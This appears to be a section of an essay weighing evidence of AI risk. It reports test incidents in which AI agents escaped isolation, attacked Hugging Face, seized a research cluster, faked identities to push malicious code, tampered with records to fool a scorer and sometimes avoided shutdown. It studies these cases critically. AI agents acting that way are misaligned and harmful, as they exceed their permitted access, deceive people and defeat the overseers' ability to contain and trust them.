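Many experiments also lack a suitable control. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. We would expect that of any model that follows instructions, so the study can't show that models hide their abilities without being told to. In other studies, researchers gave a model conflicting instructions, such as to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down, and reported that it sometimes avoided shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way between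 recommending two desserts, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

They also object that researchers seldom define what would distinguish scheming from obedience, and that researchers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm when the models may be playing a role, as an actor plays a gangster. Summerfield and colleagues don't conclude that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems, but they reject the suggestion that researchers should accept any sign of it as evidence because the stakes are high. They are right, because high stakes can justify acting on weak evidence, as with Hansson's pistol, but don't make the evidence stronger.

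### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident a year later in one of its own tests, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

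The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the agents' conduct, since they sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably because a genie may grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have approved.

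We can't use the overall figure of about 8% (ten runs in 122) as the rate at which AI agents misbehave. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI is also unsure how far the agents reasoned about these people as real rather than as part of the test.

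### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A much larger incident took place earlier the same month at Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

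OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and within a week they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following days, agents also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster.

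The agents were trying to pass the test. Each task required them to exploit one specified flaw, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Many agents had already found the answer by cheating, but their messages show that they expected an automatic scorer to reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

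OpenAI's instructions to its agents were clearer than those in AISI's test. It had told them to use only the specified flaw, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was arguably unauthorised, then carried on. But OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

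### Which complaints apply to the incidents

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about contrived stories mostly doesn't apply here, because nobody had written a scenario inviting the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the servers and the software maintainer were real. The complaint about anecdotes is also weaker than it was for earlier research, because AISI reviewed all 122 runs and counted what it found, and Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI had selected nearly all of those transcripts by searching for signs of the message exchange or the attack, so they can't show how the other agents behaved.

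The lack of controls is a serious problem because it makes it hard to tell why the agents attacked. Researchers would have to repeat the test with solvable tasks, with the safeguards on, or with no contact between agents, and compare the results. OpenAI's published figures do allow a rough comparison. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. This suggests that seemingly impossible tasks were an important cause. But OpenAI also found that the agents involved had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and nobody can separate the effects of these two factors without an experiment.

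The complaint about loaded language applies to some descriptions but not to the central facts. Without taking any view of what the agents wanted, investigators can establish that the agents used other people's passwords and copied private data. Claims about motives are less certain because they depend on the reasoning text a model produces as it works. Summerfield and colleagues warn that this text may only partly reflect what determines the model's actions. Wijk and colleagues had far too much of this text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

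Whether any of this was scheming depends on the definition, as Summerfield and colleagues would expect. OpenAI's agents pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to pass a test, but by means it had forbidden. Some tampered with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, but Greenblatt wrote in a summary of the inquiry that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agent that invented supporters for its malicious code in AISI's test is a better example of deception, though it too was pursuing the goal it had been given.

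### Two readings of the same events

On one reading, the argument about AI no longer has to rest on novelty, because people who warned that capable systems might take harmful actions nobody wanted can now point to cases. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". The events also bear on Carlsmith's premises. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. It also found that similar cheating had become more common during training and that the training had reinforced it. Carlsmith had argued that developers might teach a system unintended behavior in this way.

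The other reading is that these were contained failures of security and testing, of the kind any new software has. OpenAI and AISI had both deliberately weakened the usual protections. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs OpenAI missed, and the security research firm IANS used the headline *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars, and nobody observed anything like his next step, in which humanity permanently loses power.

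The second reading is right about how severe the incidents were, but it leaves out part of the cause. A faulty program usually fails the same way until someone fixes it, whereas these agents kept looking for new routes when the old ones closed, including after OpenAI had rebuilt the system they first used to communicate. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

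People can accept all these facts and still disagree about how much the facts should raise the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose two people both start with a 10% probability that humanity will lose control of AI, and both think an incident like this was 90% likely if it will. One raises the estimate more, because they think such incidents would be fairly rare if humanity will keep control. The other raises it less, because they expect plenty of accidents whenever companies test a new technology with the safeguards off.

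| View of such incidents | Chance if humanity will lose control | Chance if humanity will keep control | Likelihood ratio | New probability of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare if AI is controllable | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Common either way | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |

These figures are invented, but they show how the same incident can alarm one person and barely affect another without either reasoning badly. A pessimist who had expected such accidents whatever the long-term outcome should also change their estimate very little. The first person can't multiply by 3 again for AISI's incident, because the two incidents were not independent. Both happened during hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both.

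Later evidence could narrow the disagreement. It will favour the view that people can keep control if such incidents stop once developers restore the safeguards and remove impossible tasks, and the opposite view if more capable agents keep getting round each repair. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should find out, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's repairs address that cause. These questions were outside the scope of the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues, and answers to them would be more informative than another incident of the same kind.

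The incidents also bear on whether there would be any warning before an AI catastrophe. Dangerous behaviour appeared in tests while people could still stop it, which is encouraging. But in late May a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were. They let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Testing protects people only if those who can stop a test learn about the warning signs and understand them.

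### Developers' ratings and the International AI Safety Report

AI companies also rate the risks of their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report that accompanies the model, rates the risk as "low". Anthropic knows more about its models than outsiders do, but it has an interest in a low rating. The rating is also much less precise than the limits physicists calculated for colliders, since "low" could describe both a one in a million chance and a 1% chance. And even if the risk from each model is low, the risk from AI as a whole could be substantial. If each of 50 models had an independent 0.1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%.

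Companies have been more cautious about biological weapons. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That was an epistemic possibility, and the trial by Hong and colleagues narrowed it by providing evidence that a very large improvement in novices' success was unlikely, at least with mid-2025 models. The result doesn't mean the safeguards were a mistake, because the companies had to decide before anyone had it, and a smaller improvement might still matter. The trial also tested general-purpose models rather than specialised biological ones. BISI reports that only 3% of 375 specialised tools in one survey had any safeguards.

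The International AI Safety Report is a much better guide to expert opinion than the one-sentence statement of 2023, because it sets out evidence that readers can check. More than 100 experts wrote it under Bengio's leadership, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. According to Inside Privacy, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the results of the biology trial and five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not take either into account.
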